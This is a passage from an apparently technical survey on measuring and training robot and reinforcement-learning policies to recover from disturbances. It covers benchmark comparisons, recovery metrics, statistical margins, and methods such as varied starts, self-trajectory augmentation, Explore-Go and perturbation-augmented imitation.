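A policy's recovery rate can also vary widely between stages of a task, which a single overall score doesn't show. On RoboTwin, LingBot-VA recovered from bad arm positions 86 per cent of the time when the arm was approaching an object, but only 22 per cent when it was placing one. Fast-WAM recovered 50 per cent of the time when approaching and 65 per cent when placing. Fast-WAM is therefore the better choice for a robot that mostly ends up in bad positions while placing objects, although LingBot-VA has the better overall score both from ordinary starts and at recovery.

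LingBot-VA also loses its overall lead if all nine combinations of stage and deviation in the test set count equally. Fast-WAM then scores 55.6 per cent and LingBot-VA 53.2 per cent. But with equal weighting, two groups with only four and two scenarios determine 22 per cent of the score, although they make up 3 per cent of the test set.

### Whether the ranking carries over

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For n policies without ties, the formula is:

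ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a policy's ranks in the two tests, and ρ is unrelated to the initial-state distribution ρ₀. On LIBERO, UnifoLM and π0.5 each move by three places, Cosmos-Policy and Fast-WAM each move by one, and the other two keep the same rank. The squared differences add up to 20, so ρ = 1 − 120/210, or about 0.43. On RoboTwin they add up to 6, so ρ is about 0.83.

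Both correlations are positive, so the two abilities seem to be related, but six policies are a very small sample. If the rankings were unrelated, a correlation of at least 0.83 would still arise about 3 per cent of the time, and one of at least 0.43 about 21 per cent of the time. The LIBERO result alone is compatible with no relationship.

The correlation on LIBERO also depends on where the deviations came from:

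| LIBERO policy | Ordinary starts | Natural (42) | Action-perturbed (127) | Human-constructed (31) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifoLM | 98.8% | 59.5% | 43.6% | 50.3% |
| Cosmos-Policy | 97.8% | 70.5% | 48.0% | 43.9% |
| Fast-WAM | 96.8% | 67.1% | 52.8% | 41.3% |
| π0.5 | 94.2% | 58.1% | 65.0% | 70.3% |
| Being-H0.5 | 91.7% | 55.7% | 45.8% | 38.7% |
| π0 | 85.2% | 48.6% | 32.6% | 44.5% |
| **Correlation with ordinary starts** | | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

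The bias from source policies undermines the conclusion that ordinary success predicts recovery from a policy's own kind of mistake but not from outside interference. A policy that fails often from ordinary starts supplies more of the natural scenarios, and then does badly on them. π0, for instance, has the lowest ordinary score and supplied 16 of the 42. Excluding each policy's own failures lowers the correlation for natural deviations from 0.83 to 0.26, but leaves the RoboTwin correlation at 0.83.

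A better explanation for the gap between the platforms is that the LIBERO policies perform too similarly from ordinary starts. Their success rates span only 14 points, and the top four are within 5 points of each other. On RoboTwin the range is 49 points. When policies score nearly the same on one test, small differences decide their ranking, so it is unlikely to predict their ranking on another.

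Across the 17 policies in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, the rank correlation between success under ordinary conditions and success under changes during an episode is about 0.93. This mostly reflects the difference between weak and strong policies. Among the seven that succeed more than 93 per cent of the time under ordinary conditions, the correlation is only about 0.39. Ordinary tests are useful for rejecting poor policies, but an engineer choosing between several excellent ones needs a recovery test.

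### Comparison with LIBERO-Plus

Success from harder starting states might predict recovery better. The LIBERO-Plus benchmark changes LIBERO tasks in seven ways before the episode begins: the camera angle, the robot's initial position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, sensor noise and the layout of objects. Li, Zhao and colleagues compared published LIBERO-Plus results with their own recovery scores for five policies.

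| Policy | LIBERO-Plus | RoboRecover |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 85.7% | 64.4% |
| Cosmos-Policy | 82.2% | 52.1% |
| Being-H0.5 | 78.5% | 46.8% |
| π0 | 53.6% (69.4% in a rerun) | 37.8% |
| Fast-WAM | 51.5% | 54.0% |

The order is partly reversed. π0.5 comes first in both columns, but Fast-WAM goes from last to second. The rank correlation is 0.4, about the same as for ordinary starts. Cosmos-Policy leads Fast-WAM by 31 points on LIBERO-Plus but trails it by 2 at recovery. That 2-point difference is well within the margin of error, so it is safe to conclude only that Cosmos-Policy's large lead disappeared. Fast-WAM clearly beats π0 at recovery, by 16 points (interval 9 to 24).

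Li, Zhao and colleagues took the LIBERO-Plus scores from other publications rather than rerunning the tests. Two published scores for π0 differ by 16 points, so differences in software or settings could account for some of the disagreement.

Fast-WAM's low score may also come from its sensitivity to changes in the image. When *LIBERO-Pro2.0* changed the camera or other aspects of the observations before an episode, Fast-WAM succeeded only 5.2 per cent of the time, compared with 70.8 per cent for Cosmos-Policy. A benchmark with many such changes will greatly lower Fast-WAM's score. This weakness matters much less in RoboRecover, which leaves the camera alone and changes the positions of the arm and the objects. A harder starting-state test therefore predicts recovery only to the extent that recovery requires the same skills.

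### Tests on real robots

The experiments described so far were all simulated. Tests on physical robots are smaller, but they show some of the largest gaps between success with and without disturbances. In *Imagining Recovery* (2026), a policy succeeded in 58 of 60 undisturbed attempts but only 21 of 100 disturbed ones. The same policy succeeded in 90 of 100 disturbed attempts with an added recovery procedure, so most of the disturbed tasks were still possible.

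*Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (Yu and Qiu, 2026) instead measured how often each policy recovered from mistakes during ordinary attempts on a low-cost robot arm. The rate ranged from about 3 per cent for SmolVLA to 31 per cent for π0.5. This test is realistic, but it cannot show whether ordinary success predicts recovery, because correcting mistakes itself raises a policy's success rate and each policy faces only its own mistakes.

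In *EgoRecovery*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained robots by imitation on four table-top tasks, such as stacking cubes and putting a brush in a cup. They tested each policy 80 times from normal starts and 80 times from staged failures. A policy trained only on successful demonstrations completed 37.5 per cent of the normal attempts and none of the recovery attempts. With another 300 demonstrations, of people doing the tasks successfully by hand, the policy completed 45 per cent of the normal attempts and still none of the recovery attempts.

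These policies were mediocre even from normal starts, so their failure to recover is less surprising than UnifoLM's would be. But the staged failures were not intrinsically harder than the normal starts, since a policy that also learned from demonstrations of recovery succeeded in 85 per cent of the recovery attempts and 80 per cent of the normal ones. The first policies lacked practice in the failure states. Li, Mao and colleagues give the same explanation for why some of their robust teams recovered badly.

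## How to test generalisation and how to test resilience

Suppose the engineer wants to know how well the robot walks from postures it has never trained on, and also how well it recovers from a trip. These questions call for separate tests. The generalisation test is simpler, because the designer can specify the starting states in advance:

1. Fix the range. Before training, list what varies at reset, within what limits and with what probabilities, such as a tilt drawn uniformly between −15 and 15 degrees.
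2. Split the draws. Reserve some starting states for the final test and others for choosing between versions of the policy, and train only on the rest.
3. Run whole episodes. The policy controls each episode from the first step to the last, and every policy under comparison gets the same test starts.
4. Report the mean and the gap. Give the average return or success rate from the test starts, its margin of error, and the difference from the training starts.

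Khoshnazar, Dehghani Tezerjani and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach in *CAPABLE*, a study of robot arms with faulty joints. Before any training, they set aside starting states for testing each task. They then ran every method on the same 300 episodes for each combination of task and fault.

Using different random seeds for training and testing separates their starting states only if the seed determines the starting state, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. *Think Before You Distill* (2026) used one seed while restoring the performance of compressed robot policies and other seeds for testing. Both stages shared task configurations, types of change and saved starting states, so a new seed altered only chance events during the episode. The paper acknowledges that its results don't show transfer to new configurations.

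A designer can also test policies outside the training range. In one test, *RobustRLlib* (2026) trains policies with a delay of one to three steps before each action takes effect, then evaluates them with a delay of four. The longer delay is still a known condition, but the designer should report its score separately from scores within the training range.

### The recovery test

A recovery test needs more steps, because the tester has to create the states as well as choose them:

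1. Choose the disturbance families. A family is a group of disturbances with a common mechanism, such as snagged feet, shoves to the torso or false sensor readings.
2. Produce perturbed states. Apply each disturbance during an ordinary episode and let the physics run.
3. End the disturbance. Check that the cable is off the foot or that the sensor works again.
4. Screen for recoverability. Look for evidence that some policy could still complete the task from each state.
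5. Hand over control. State what the policy remembers at this point and how many steps it has left.
6. Score the attempts. Report the recovery rate for each family, the time taken and the margin of error.

### Shared states or each policy's own

Testing all policies from the same set of perturbed states allows a fair ranking, as in the example of the fast and slow walkers. Testing each policy from the perturbed states that arise in its own runs shows its risk in use.

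The two kinds of test can be combined. If c stands for a kind of perturbed state, such as a stumble or a fall, then:

risk of failure after a disturbance = Σ P(c) × (1 − R(c))

P(c) is how often the disturbance leaves this policy in a state of kind c, and R(c) is how often the policy recovers from there. The engineer has to measure P(c) with the policy in control during the disturbance, but can estimate R(c) from a shared set of states if the stumbles and falls in it resemble the policy's own. Measuring the two separately shows whether to work on preventing falls or on getting up after them.

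### Producing the perturbed states

The quickest way to produce a perturbed state is to edit the simulator, which also lets the tester change one thing at a time. Witty and colleagues recommend such single changes for finding the cause of a failure, because states taken from the middle of other players' games differ from familiar ones in several ways at once.

However, an edited state may be physically impossible. The robot's foot might be inside the floor, and a failure from there is not evidence against the policy. A benchmark described in *CARE* (2026) injects a deviation into an ordinary attempt, then lets the physics run before handing over control. Li, Zhao and colleagues avoid editing by replaying recorded actions. Small differences can grow during replay when objects touch, but about 97 per cent of their reconstructions passed the checks.

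A tester can also perturb the agent's state with random actions, but Witty and colleagues warn that the agent may still end up in a state it often visits, or that the episode may end before the random actions do. If the tester discards episodes that end early, the test leaves out the worst accidents.

The tester also has to decide how often each deviation appears. For training, *CARE* drew deviations uniformly from a preset range. For testing, it first ran ordinary policies to see which deviations occurred at each stage of a task, then drew from those frequencies, which brings the score closer to what a user would experience. But the test also varies the lighting, the table's texture and the shapes of objects, so a policy may fail because of these changes rather than the deviation. Running the same scenes without the deviation would help separate the causes.

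### Ending the disturbance and handing over

If the disturbance never ends, the test measures robustness. Khoshnazar and colleagues describe their work as fault recovery, but the joint stays faulty while the arm tries to finish its task. To test resilience, they would have to release the joint and start the test from wherever the arm had ended up.

The timing of the handover also affects the result, because if the tester waits after the disturbance ends, whichever policy is in control can improve the situation or make it worse. When Li, Zhao and colleagues let the policy π0.5 take over 30 steps earlier than usual, its recovery rate rose from 64.4 to 74.0 per cent.

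Memory is harder to handle because clearing it can help a policy by removing false readings or harm it by removing useful ones, as the earlier examples of the drone and the Frozen T-Maze suggest. Li, Mao and colleagues clear a recurrent network's memory before each test episode, and Li, Zhao and colleagues also start policies with an empty history.

Liu and colleagues found some evidence that earlier observations help. They gave two robot policies the first camera image of the task as well as the current one. Average recovery rose from 17.8 to 18.9 per cent for GR00T N1.5 and from 23.0 to 26.8 per cent for OpenVLA-OFT. (The paper's text gives 20.8 instead of 23.0, but its results for the four groups of tasks average 23.0.)

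An engineer can measure the effect of memory by testing a policy twice from each state, once with an empty memory and once after feeding it the observations recorded during the accident. A fresh start also cancels any actions left in the chunk that the policy was carrying out. In the model that Khoshnazar and colleagues used, a chunk is up to eight actions long.

The number of steps a policy gets in the test should match the intended use. Li, Zhao and colleagues give each policy the full number of steps for the task, which is reasonable if only the final result matters. But a robot that trips at step 800 of a 1,000-step task has only 200 steps left, so a policy that needs 400 steps to get up would fail in practice even though it passed the test.

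### Screening for recoverability

One successful attempt proves that a state is recoverable, but even many failures may only mean that the reference policies are weak. To find out what score was possible on Amidar boards with one to four enemies removed, Witty and colleagues trained an agent on those boards. It scored only 14 per cent of what the original agent scored on the ordinary board, although fewer enemies should make the game easier. Anyone using this agent as the standard would have badly underestimated the achievable score.

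Li, Zhao and colleagues' screening rule, which requires at least 2 successes in 20 attempts, can also discard recoverable states. If each attempt from a state has a 5 per cent chance of success, the rule would discard that state about 74 per cent of the time. It would always discard a state from which only a better policy could recover, so the test could never show that a new policy can recover from such states.

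A safer approach is to sort states into those known to be recoverable, those known to be physically unrecoverable, and those that remain unresolved. For example, suppose a policy is tested on 200 perturbed states, of which 150 are known to be recoverable, 20 are unrecoverable and 30 are unresolved. The policy recovers from 90 of the 150 and from none of the others. Its recovery rate among recoverable states is 60 per cent if all the unresolved states are unrecoverable, and 50 per cent if they are all recoverable. The tester can report both figures. If a later policy recovers from an unresolved state, that state moves to the recoverable group.

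Khoshnazar and colleagues chose their tasks without using results from the fault reserved for testing. The uncorrected robot never succeeded with that fault on any of the 16 tasks they kept. A better policy could therefore improve on this result, though some of the tasks may be impossible.

### Measuring recovery

The recovery rate R is the average success rate over N perturbed states, with equal weight for each state:

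R = (1/N) Σ (successes from state i / attempts from state i)

Daneshmand and colleagues use "recovery rate" differently, to mean the share of time steps on which a separate recovery controller is in charge. In their work, a high rate means that the robot often needs help from that controller.

R depends on how hard the states are, so it helps to run a reference policy from the same states and divide:

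Q = R of the tested policy / R of the reference policy

A third measure is the time to recover. Let Tᵢ be the time from handover until the robot is walking normally again, and let L be the time limit. The average is:

M = (1/N) Σ min(Tᵢ, L), where a failed attempt counts as L

These measures can rank policies differently. Suppose two walking policies are each tested from 100 of their own perturbed states, with a 10-second limit. Policy A mostly stumbles and policy B mostly falls.

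| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate R | 80% | 60% |
| Reference policy's rate from the same states | 95% | 60% |
| Relative recovery Q | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Time taken by each successful recovery | 6 s | 2 s |
| Average time M | 6.8 s | 5.2 s |

Policy A recovers more often than policy B, but from easier states, and B does better relative to the reference. B also has less downtime on average, even though it fails twice as often. An engineer who can't easily reach a fallen robot should prefer A, while one whose robots block a busy corridor might choose B. If both policies had started from the same states, Q would have ranked them in the same order as R.

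A reference can provide a lower limit as well as an upper one. *RobustRLlib* scales some of its scores so that a policy acting at random gets 0 and a trained reference policy gets 1. For recovery, a policy that carries on as if nothing had happened would make a useful lower limit, because some perturbations are harmless.

Other measures can be misleading, such as recovery degradation, which Liu and colleagues define as the proportion of performance lost after a failure. A policy whose success rate drops from 90 to 36 per cent has a degradation of 60 per cent. One that drops from 15.0 to 6.7 per cent has a better score of 55 per cent, even though the first policy succeeds over five times as often after the failure.

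They also define recovery consistency as 1 minus the standard deviation of recovery rates across tasks, so a policy that never recovers would get a perfect score. The two models that Liu and colleagues single out for high consistency, Cosmos-Predict2-Policy and Wan2-Policy, had low recovery rates in most categories, so part of their consistency may come from failing nearly everywhere.

Measures of recovery time can mislead in a similar way. *Primitive Subspaces Mediate Few-Shot Transfer in VLAs* (2026) counts a policy as recovered once its predicted action is again close to the action it would normally choose at that stage. A policy that ignored the disturbance and kept producing its normal actions would seem to recover immediately.

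The same paper treats attempts that fail within half a second as censored, meaning that observation stopped before the outcome was known. It plots Kaplan–Meier curves, which estimate the share of attempts still unrecovered at each point in time. Suppose 40 of 100 attempts fail after 0.4 seconds and the other 60 recover after 2 seconds. With the failures censored, the curve would show that all 100 had recovered by 2 seconds, when only 60 had. Failed attempts should instead be counted as never recovering.

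### How many perturbed states are enough

With one attempt from each of N independent states, the 95 per cent margin of error is about:

1.96 × √(R(1 − R)/N)

For 200 states and a recovery rate of 50 per cent, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way. Halving it takes 800 states. Repeating attempts from the same 200 states is a poor substitute for testing more states. Five attempts per state would reduce the margin to about 3 points if every attempt had an independent 50 per cent chance of success, but would not reduce it if attempts from the same state always had the same result.

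Margins of error are wider for separate families of disturbance, at about 14 points for 50 attempts with a 50 per cent success rate. *FlowDPG* (2026) reports 50 trials of each disturbance for a robot that puts small pods into a case. When the experimenters returned a grasped object to its tray, the robot recovered in 78 per cent of trials before a further round of reinforcement learning and 92 per cent after it. This 14-point improvement has a margin of error of about 14 points, so chance could nearly account for it.

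Starting two policies, A and B, from the same states makes their comparison more precise. Suppose that out of 200 states, both policies recover from 80, only A from 30, only B from 10, and neither from 80. A leads by 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6. If the policies had achieved the same rates on separate sets of 200 states, the margin of error would have been about 10, too wide to be confident that A was better.

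### Keeping the disturbances unknown

Many recovery tests use new examples of the kinds of disturbance seen in training. *Back to the Familiar Future* (2026) describes a method trained on simulated failures and tested on separate episodes generated by the same procedure, which includes shifting the robot's gripper or the target object sideways. Ge and colleagues also train and test on the same families of failure, in different configurations, and state that this measures transfer within related recovery behaviour.

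Such tests show whether a policy has only memorised its training examples. They reveal little about how it would handle a disturbance that nobody foresaw, especially since Li, Mao and colleagues found that resilience after one type of disturbance doesn't reliably predict resilience after another. To imitate an unforeseen disturbance, the tester has to exclude a whole family of disturbances from training. For example, an engineer could train the walking robot on shoves and sensor faults, then test it on snagged feet.

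Khoshnazar and colleagues provide a good example of such a test, although the faults they studied were persistent. They trained a small network to correct the movements of a robot arm controlled by a frozen vision-language-action model. During training, they locked four of the arm's seven joints, one at a time. They reserved another joint for testing and did not use its results to choose tasks, settings or versions of the policy. They then tested the network with that joint locked and with five other kinds of fault in the same joint. Their baseline was a correction network of the same size, trained the same way, but without the part of the design that treats all joints alike.

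| Fault in the reserved joint | No correction | Baseline | CAPABLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked throughout | 24.8% | 41.9% | 59.3% |
| Locked partway through | 50.4% | 61.5% | 72.4% |
| Extra damping | 45.8% | 55.6% | 67.8% |
| Extra friction | 40.6% | 51.8% | 64.2% |
| Weakened motor | 44.2% | 64.1% | 62.3% |
| Restricted range | 32.7% | 54.7% | 48.2% |

Both networks improved on the uncorrected robot in every row, so what they had learned from locked joints helped with other faults. CAPABLE beat the baseline on three of the five new kinds of fault. Khoshnazar and colleagues point out that these three resemble a locked joint, because the joint moves less than commanded.

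A disturbance with a new name may be much like one used in training. For instance, a joint that locks partway through an episode is hardly a new kind of fault. Testers should explain how the mechanism behind a family of disturbances reserved for testing differs from those used in training.

The result can also depend on which family researchers reserve. In a smaller experiment on eight tasks, Khoshnazar and colleagues repeated the training six times, reserving a different joint each time. The success rate with the reserved joint locked ranged from 48.2 to 88.1 per cent, so reserving only one joint could have been very misleading.

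Disturbances reserved for testing stop being unknown if developers use the results to improve the policy. Suppose an engineer tests ten saved versions of a policy on 200 perturbed states each, and all ten have a true recovery rate of 50 per cent. If their sampling errors are independent, the highest score will be about 55 per cent on average, by luck alone. Li, Mao and colleagues' early-stopping rule has this flaw. The engineer should choose a version using a separate set of disturbances, then run the final test once on the reserved set.

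For a public benchmark, an outside body can keep the test states secret and run submitted policies itself. It should also limit the number of submissions, since developers can learn from repeated scores even if they never see the states.

### When the recovery data are public

Publishing perturbed states for training changes what later scores measure. In RoboRecover, for example, the 800 public training scenarios for each platform closely resemble the test scenarios. On RoboTwin, both sets come from failures of the same four policies. On LIBERO, random errors in the arm's movements account for about 63 per cent of both sets.

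Suppose a policy that has never trained on these scenarios recovers from 50 per cent of the test set. Its developers then train it on the 800 public scenarios, and it recovers from 70 per cent. The policy has become more resilient to this kind of mishap, which may be very useful. But the test states are now new samples from a distribution it has trained on, so the 70 per cent measures generalisation over known perturbed states. That score isn't directly comparable with the score of a policy that never saw the training set, and it doesn't show how either policy would handle a different kind of accident.

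Liu and colleagues tested whether training on recovery data has wider benefits. They trained two policies on a mixture of ordinary demonstrations and human demonstrations of recovery, then tested them on scenarios not used in training. GR00T N1.5's recovery rate rose from 17.8 to 21.2 per cent, and OpenVLA-OFT's from 23.0 to 25.4 per cent. Success in ordinary attempts hardly changed: from 86.5 to 87.2 per cent for GR00T N1.5, and from 97.1 to 96.6 per cent for OpenVLA-OFT. They conclude that the learned recovery transfers poorly to mistakes that policies make during ordinary attempts.

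These figures don't establish that conclusion, because even perfect transfer would have raised ordinary success only slightly. GR00T N1.5 originally failed in 13.5 per cent of ordinary attempts. If it recovered from 17.8 per cent of its mishaps, and no attempt had more than one, about 16.4 per cent of attempts included a mishap. Recovering from 21.2 per cent of them would have raised ordinary success to 87.1 per cent, almost exactly what Liu and colleagues observed. The same calculation for OpenVLA-OFT gives 97.2 per cent. The observed rate was 0.6 points lower, which could be chance.

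A policy may learn something general from public recovery data, such as how to regain its balance. Lan and colleagues found some support for this in their takeover tests. They trained new humanoid walkers partly from states visited by 16 other agents, all trained with the SAC algorithm. The failure rate fell from 38.0 to 13.2 per cent when the walkers took over from SAC agents outside this group, and from 48.8 to 25.0 per cent when they took over from PPO agents, whose states had played no part in training. But when the training used states from only one other agent, the failure rates rose to 55.7 per cent for SAC and 59.3 per cent for PPO, possibly because the walkers overfitted to that agent's way of moving.

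An engineer therefore has to test each time whether recovery training transfers. The engineer can train one copy of a policy with the public data and one without, then compare them on both the public test set and a reserved family. In Khoshnazar and colleagues' experiment, CAPABLE raised success by 45.1 points on joints that had been locked in training and by 34.5 points on the reserved joint. The baseline's gains were 32.2 and 17.1 points, so it lost nearly half its benefit on the reserved joint, while CAPABLE lost about a quarter.

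## Training on states from which the policy must recover

If a policy fails to recover because it has never practised recovering, it can be trained on states that require recovery. A designer can start training episodes in such states, have the agent find them by exploring, or alter the demonstrations from which the policy learns. In each case, the designer must decide where these states come from and how the policy learns what to do in them.

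### Starting some episodes on the floor

In 2017, Rajeswaran and colleagues redesigned the tasks on which their simulated walkers had proved so brittle. Some episodes now began with the walker lying face down, and a fall no longer ended the episode. They also changed the reward:

r = v − 3(h − h*)² − 0.1‖a‖²

Here v is forward speed, h is the height of the torso, h* is the desired height and a is the action, so the last term penalises large torques. The middle term encourages the robot to get up before it can walk, because it loses less reward with its torso half raised than flat on the floor.

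The walkers learned to get up and to walk as parts of one task. Rajeswaran and colleagues then pushed walkers and one-legged hoppers for half a second, although no training episode had included a push. Robots trained from varied starts travelled farther than robots trained from narrow ones, even when the narrow-start robots' training episodes had continued after a fall. Distance travelled reflects both how well a robot withstands the push and how well it recovers.

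The share of floor starts matters because training maximises an average score. In the earlier example, where one episode in a hundred started on the floor, being unable to get up lowered the score by less than 1 per cent. If one in two started there, it would lower the score by 44 per cent.

Recent work on humanoid robots starts a large share of training episodes in states that require recovery. In *ReLoco* (2026), half of the simulated robots start from a random moment in a getting-up movement, anywhere from fallen to nearly upright. Every 15 to 20 seconds, the simulator also suddenly changes the robot's velocity by up to 5 metres per second forwards or backwards, which can knock it over. Because of these pushes, the policy trains on the falls it currently has as well as on postures chosen by a designer. At first, an artificial force helps the robot get up. Once the robot gets up in more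 than 80 per cent of recent attempts, the force shrinks by 20 newtons each time it starts from a fallen position, until the force reaches zero.

*KungfuAthleteBot* (2026) similarly trains one policy on a random mixture of ordinary starts and fallen poses. It has no recorded movements of getting up from those poses, so the policy has to learn this from the reward.

*UniReLo* (2026) chooses pairs of fallen posture and terrain with a probability proportional to:

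λ₁(1 − V) + λ₂I + λ₃/√(N + 1)

V is the robot's recent average return from that pair, scaled from 0 to 1. I is the variance of the posture's success rate across terrains, N is the number of times the robot has tried the pair, and the λs are weights. The formula favours pairs that are difficult, sensitive to terrain or rarely tried. One weakness is that V is always low for a pair from which the robot cannot recover, so the pair keeps nearly the full weight of the first term however often the robot fails.

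All these methods need a simulator that can put the robot in any posture. Daneshmand and colleagues point out that a fall on real hardware can cause damage that resetting the robot won't repair.

### Returning to the agent's own past

A designer who doesn't know which postures to list can take them from the agent's history. Early in training, an agent passes through many states that it later stops visiting. Lan and colleagues use these states in self-trajectory augmentation, or STA, which they added to the SAC algorithm:

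1. In about 10 per cent of episodes, start normally and run for up to 1,000 steps. In the rest, restore a stored state and run for up to 100 steps.
2. Score each state visited by the sum of the next 50 rewards, and store it if it ranks in the top 75 per cent of the latest batch.
3. To choose a starting state, draw five stored states at random from those whose scores are still high enough by the agent's current standard.
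4. Start from the one with the lowest Q(s, π(s)).

Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of its return if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. A low value suggests that the agent is likely to fail. Lan and colleagues tested this with humanoid walkers that took over from other SAC agents. The average Q was 103 in states from which the walker then failed, 305 in states from which it succeeded, and 590 in states it reached under its own policy.

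The table shows how often humanoid walkers failed after taking over mid-stride. The last column gives results from the earlier experiment in which walkers practised from the states of 16 other agents.

| Agent handing over | Ordinary SAC | STA, random stored states | STA, lowest Q of five | States from 16 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 38.0% | 19.7% | 5.8% | 13.2% |
| TD3 | 33.6% | 9.3% | 3.8% | 7.8% |
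| PPO | 48.8% | 26.1% | 10.0% | 25.0% |
| PPO trained against observation errors | 83.8% | 64.2% | 25.2% | 58.1% |

Restarting from random old states helps a good deal, and choosing states that look hard helps much more. The choice matters less on the one-legged Hopper, where the Q value was nearly the same before failures (337) as before successes (355). On Hopper, STA cut failures after SAC takeovers from 32.6 to 9.8 per cent, while practice from states reached by 16 other agents cut them to 2.6 per cent.

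These figures somewhat overstate how well STA performs, because Lan and colleagues compared settings on the same kinds of takeover for which they report results. On Hopper, STA's failure rate after SAC takeovers ranged from 9.8 to 23.6 per cent depending on how strictly it filtered its stored states, though even the highest rate was lower than that of ordinary SAC.

Storing old experience doesn't have the same effect. SAC already learns from stored transitions, and Lan and colleagues let it keep all three million of them. Its failure rate after SAC takeovers was still 34.1 per cent on Humanoid. On Walker2d it was 41.3 per cent, compared with 26.9 per cent for ordinary SAC. Restarting from an old state lets the agent find out what its current policy would do there, while stored transitions only show what an earlier policy did.

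STA requires a simulator that can restore a saved state exactly, and rewards frequent enough for 50 steps to be informative. Because 50 steps last three-quarters of a second for the humanoid, the scoring rule tends to discard states from which the robot fell almost at once. Episodes also end at a fall, so STA can teach a walker to regain its balance from an odd posture, but not to get up.

### Exploring before the task begins

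STA depends on states that the agent happened to visit, but an agent can also seek out unfamiliar ones. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) shows the effect of doing so in a five-by-five grid. During training, the agent always started in one corner and had to reach the other corner on the same side. In the test, it started from a corner on the opposite side.

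One agent explored by taking occasional random actions, and the other favoured actions it had seldom tried. Both soon found the best route from the training start, but only the second reliably found the best route from the test start. Both agents learned with tables of values, which do not generalise between squares, so the second did better only because it had practised in the part of the grid where the test began.

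Weltevrede and colleagues build exploration into the start of each episode. Their method, Explore-Go, works as follows:

1. Draw a number k at random between 0 and a fixed maximum.
2. For k steps, follow a separate exploration policy that ignores the task's reward.
3. Treat the resulting state as the start of the episode, clear any memory, and hand over to the main policy.
4. Train the main policy only on what happens after the handover.

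Unlike STA, this method does not require the ability to restore saved states, because the agent reaches each new starting state by acting. This limits the starting states to those the agent can reach, and on a real robot the exploration itself would have to be safe.

The fourth step throws away the exploration data, which may seem wasteful. Weltevrede and colleagues do this because those data can teach the agent wrong values. Many algorithms learn Q by moving Q(s, a) towards a target:

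target = r + γQ(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the current policy would choose there. Suppose that while exploring, the walking robot drops into a deep crouch, from which standing up would be worth 400. The exploration policy then chooses a different action, so the agent never observes the result of standing up, and its estimate for the crouch stays at 50. With a reward of 5 and a γ of 0.99, the target for entering the crouch is 54.5 when it should be 401. The crouch is now in the training data, but the agent has learned far too low a value for it. With Explore-Go, the main policy would take over in the crouch, and the agent could learn that the robot can stand up.

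Weltevrede and colleagues looked for this problem in Four Rooms, where they could calculate the correct values. When they added some random transitions to a DQN agent's data, its performance in new grids improved slightly, but its average value error across the training grids rose. They also tested a component of Jiang and colleagues' method, in which parallel copies of the agent explore to different degrees throughout training. These agents tried a larger share of the possible states and actions than Explore-Go did, but their value estimates were much less accurate and they performed worse in new grids. Increasing DQN's exploration gave a similar result.

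This pattern fits the idea that coverage helps less when the values are wrong, but, as Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't prove that wrong values caused the difference. The random transitions still helped slightly on balance. The study also qualifies the earlier advice to encourage exploration in teams of agents, because a policy that explores more may not learn what to do in the states it finds.

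Explore-Go improved performance in new grids with both DQN and PPO. These grids were unreachable in training, so the gains show some generalisation beyond the states practised. Explore-Go also improved the performance of a recurrent agent in a three-dimensional maze seen through a camera. Most of the tasks involved reaching a position, and none tested recovery from a disturbance.

### Searching for the most harmful starts

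A designer can also search for the starting states that harm the policy's performance most. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, did this in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and deliver onion soup. One policy controlled both cooks. Before play began, an attacker could make up to three changes to the kitchen. Each change put an onion or a dish on an empty counter, or onions in an empty pot. All of the resulting arrangements were reachable through ordinary play.

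Wang and Liu took a trained policy and improved it in three steps:

1. Estimate how much each change would lower the probability of the policy's usual actions, leave out changes that it often meets anyway, and combine the worst. Keep five of the resulting kitchens and add five with random changes.
2. Train the policy by imitation to act in the altered kitchens roughly as it would in the usual one.
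3. Continue with reinforcement learning from a mixture of usual and altered kitchens.

The second step is included because reinforcement learning has no reward to learn from if the policy never earns any in an altered kitchen. The same problem arises when a robot never gets its torso off the floor, and *ReLoco* solves it with a helping force.

The scores in the table are averages over six kitchen layouts. The policy in the first row had as much extra training as the one in the last row, but only from the usual kitchen.

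| Training | Usual kitchen | Random changes | Chosen changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra practice in the usual kitchen | 374 | 46 | 18 |
| Training against small observation errors | 248 | 64 | 44 |
| Varied starts | 368 | 193 | 129 |
| All three steps | 418 | 249 | 164 |

The policy trained without altered kitchens lost nearly all of its score when a few stray onions and dishes were present. Varied starts accounted for most of the improvement. The third and fourth rows used the same starting kitchens, including the deliberately harmful ones, so the further gain in the fourth row comes from the training procedure, not the choice of kitchens. The experiment doesn't show how much the search for harmful starts contributed.

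The final policy still lost about 60 per cent of its score when the attacker chose the changes, and all the changes were of the three kinds used in training.

### Supplying the corrections by imitation

A policy that learns by imitation can't discover a correction through trial and error, so the training data have to imply one. DAgger asks an expert what to do in each new state, which is expensive. Park and Lee (2026), in *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?*, try to get the same benefit from demonstrations that already exist. Their method, perturbation-augmented recovery supervision (PARS), applies to policies that plan a sequence of actions, in this case 20 at a time:

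1. Take a recorded moment from a successful demonstration.
2. Add small random errors to the robot's readings of its own joints and gripper, as if the arm were slightly out of place. Leave the description of the scene unchanged.
3. Have the policy plan 20 steps from there.
4. Penalise only the last ten steps for differing from the demonstration.

PARS trains the policy on demonstrations with altered joint readings as well as on the unaltered demonstrations. Suppose the elbow should move from 40 to 60 degrees, but the altered reading puts it at 45. PARS requires the elbow to match the demonstrated angles from the eleventh step on. It provides no target angles for the first ten steps, so the network has to generate the path back to the demonstration.

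Nothing forces the network to fill them in sensibly. Park and Lee show that under certain assumptions, the distance between those first steps and the demonstrated motion is at most:

η + L√d · δ

Here η is the distance without any perturbation, L measures how much the plan changes when the readings change, d is the number of readings and δ is the largest error in any of them. The bound grows in proportion to δ, so it is useful only for perturbed states near a demonstration. A large displacement may also take more than ten steps to correct.

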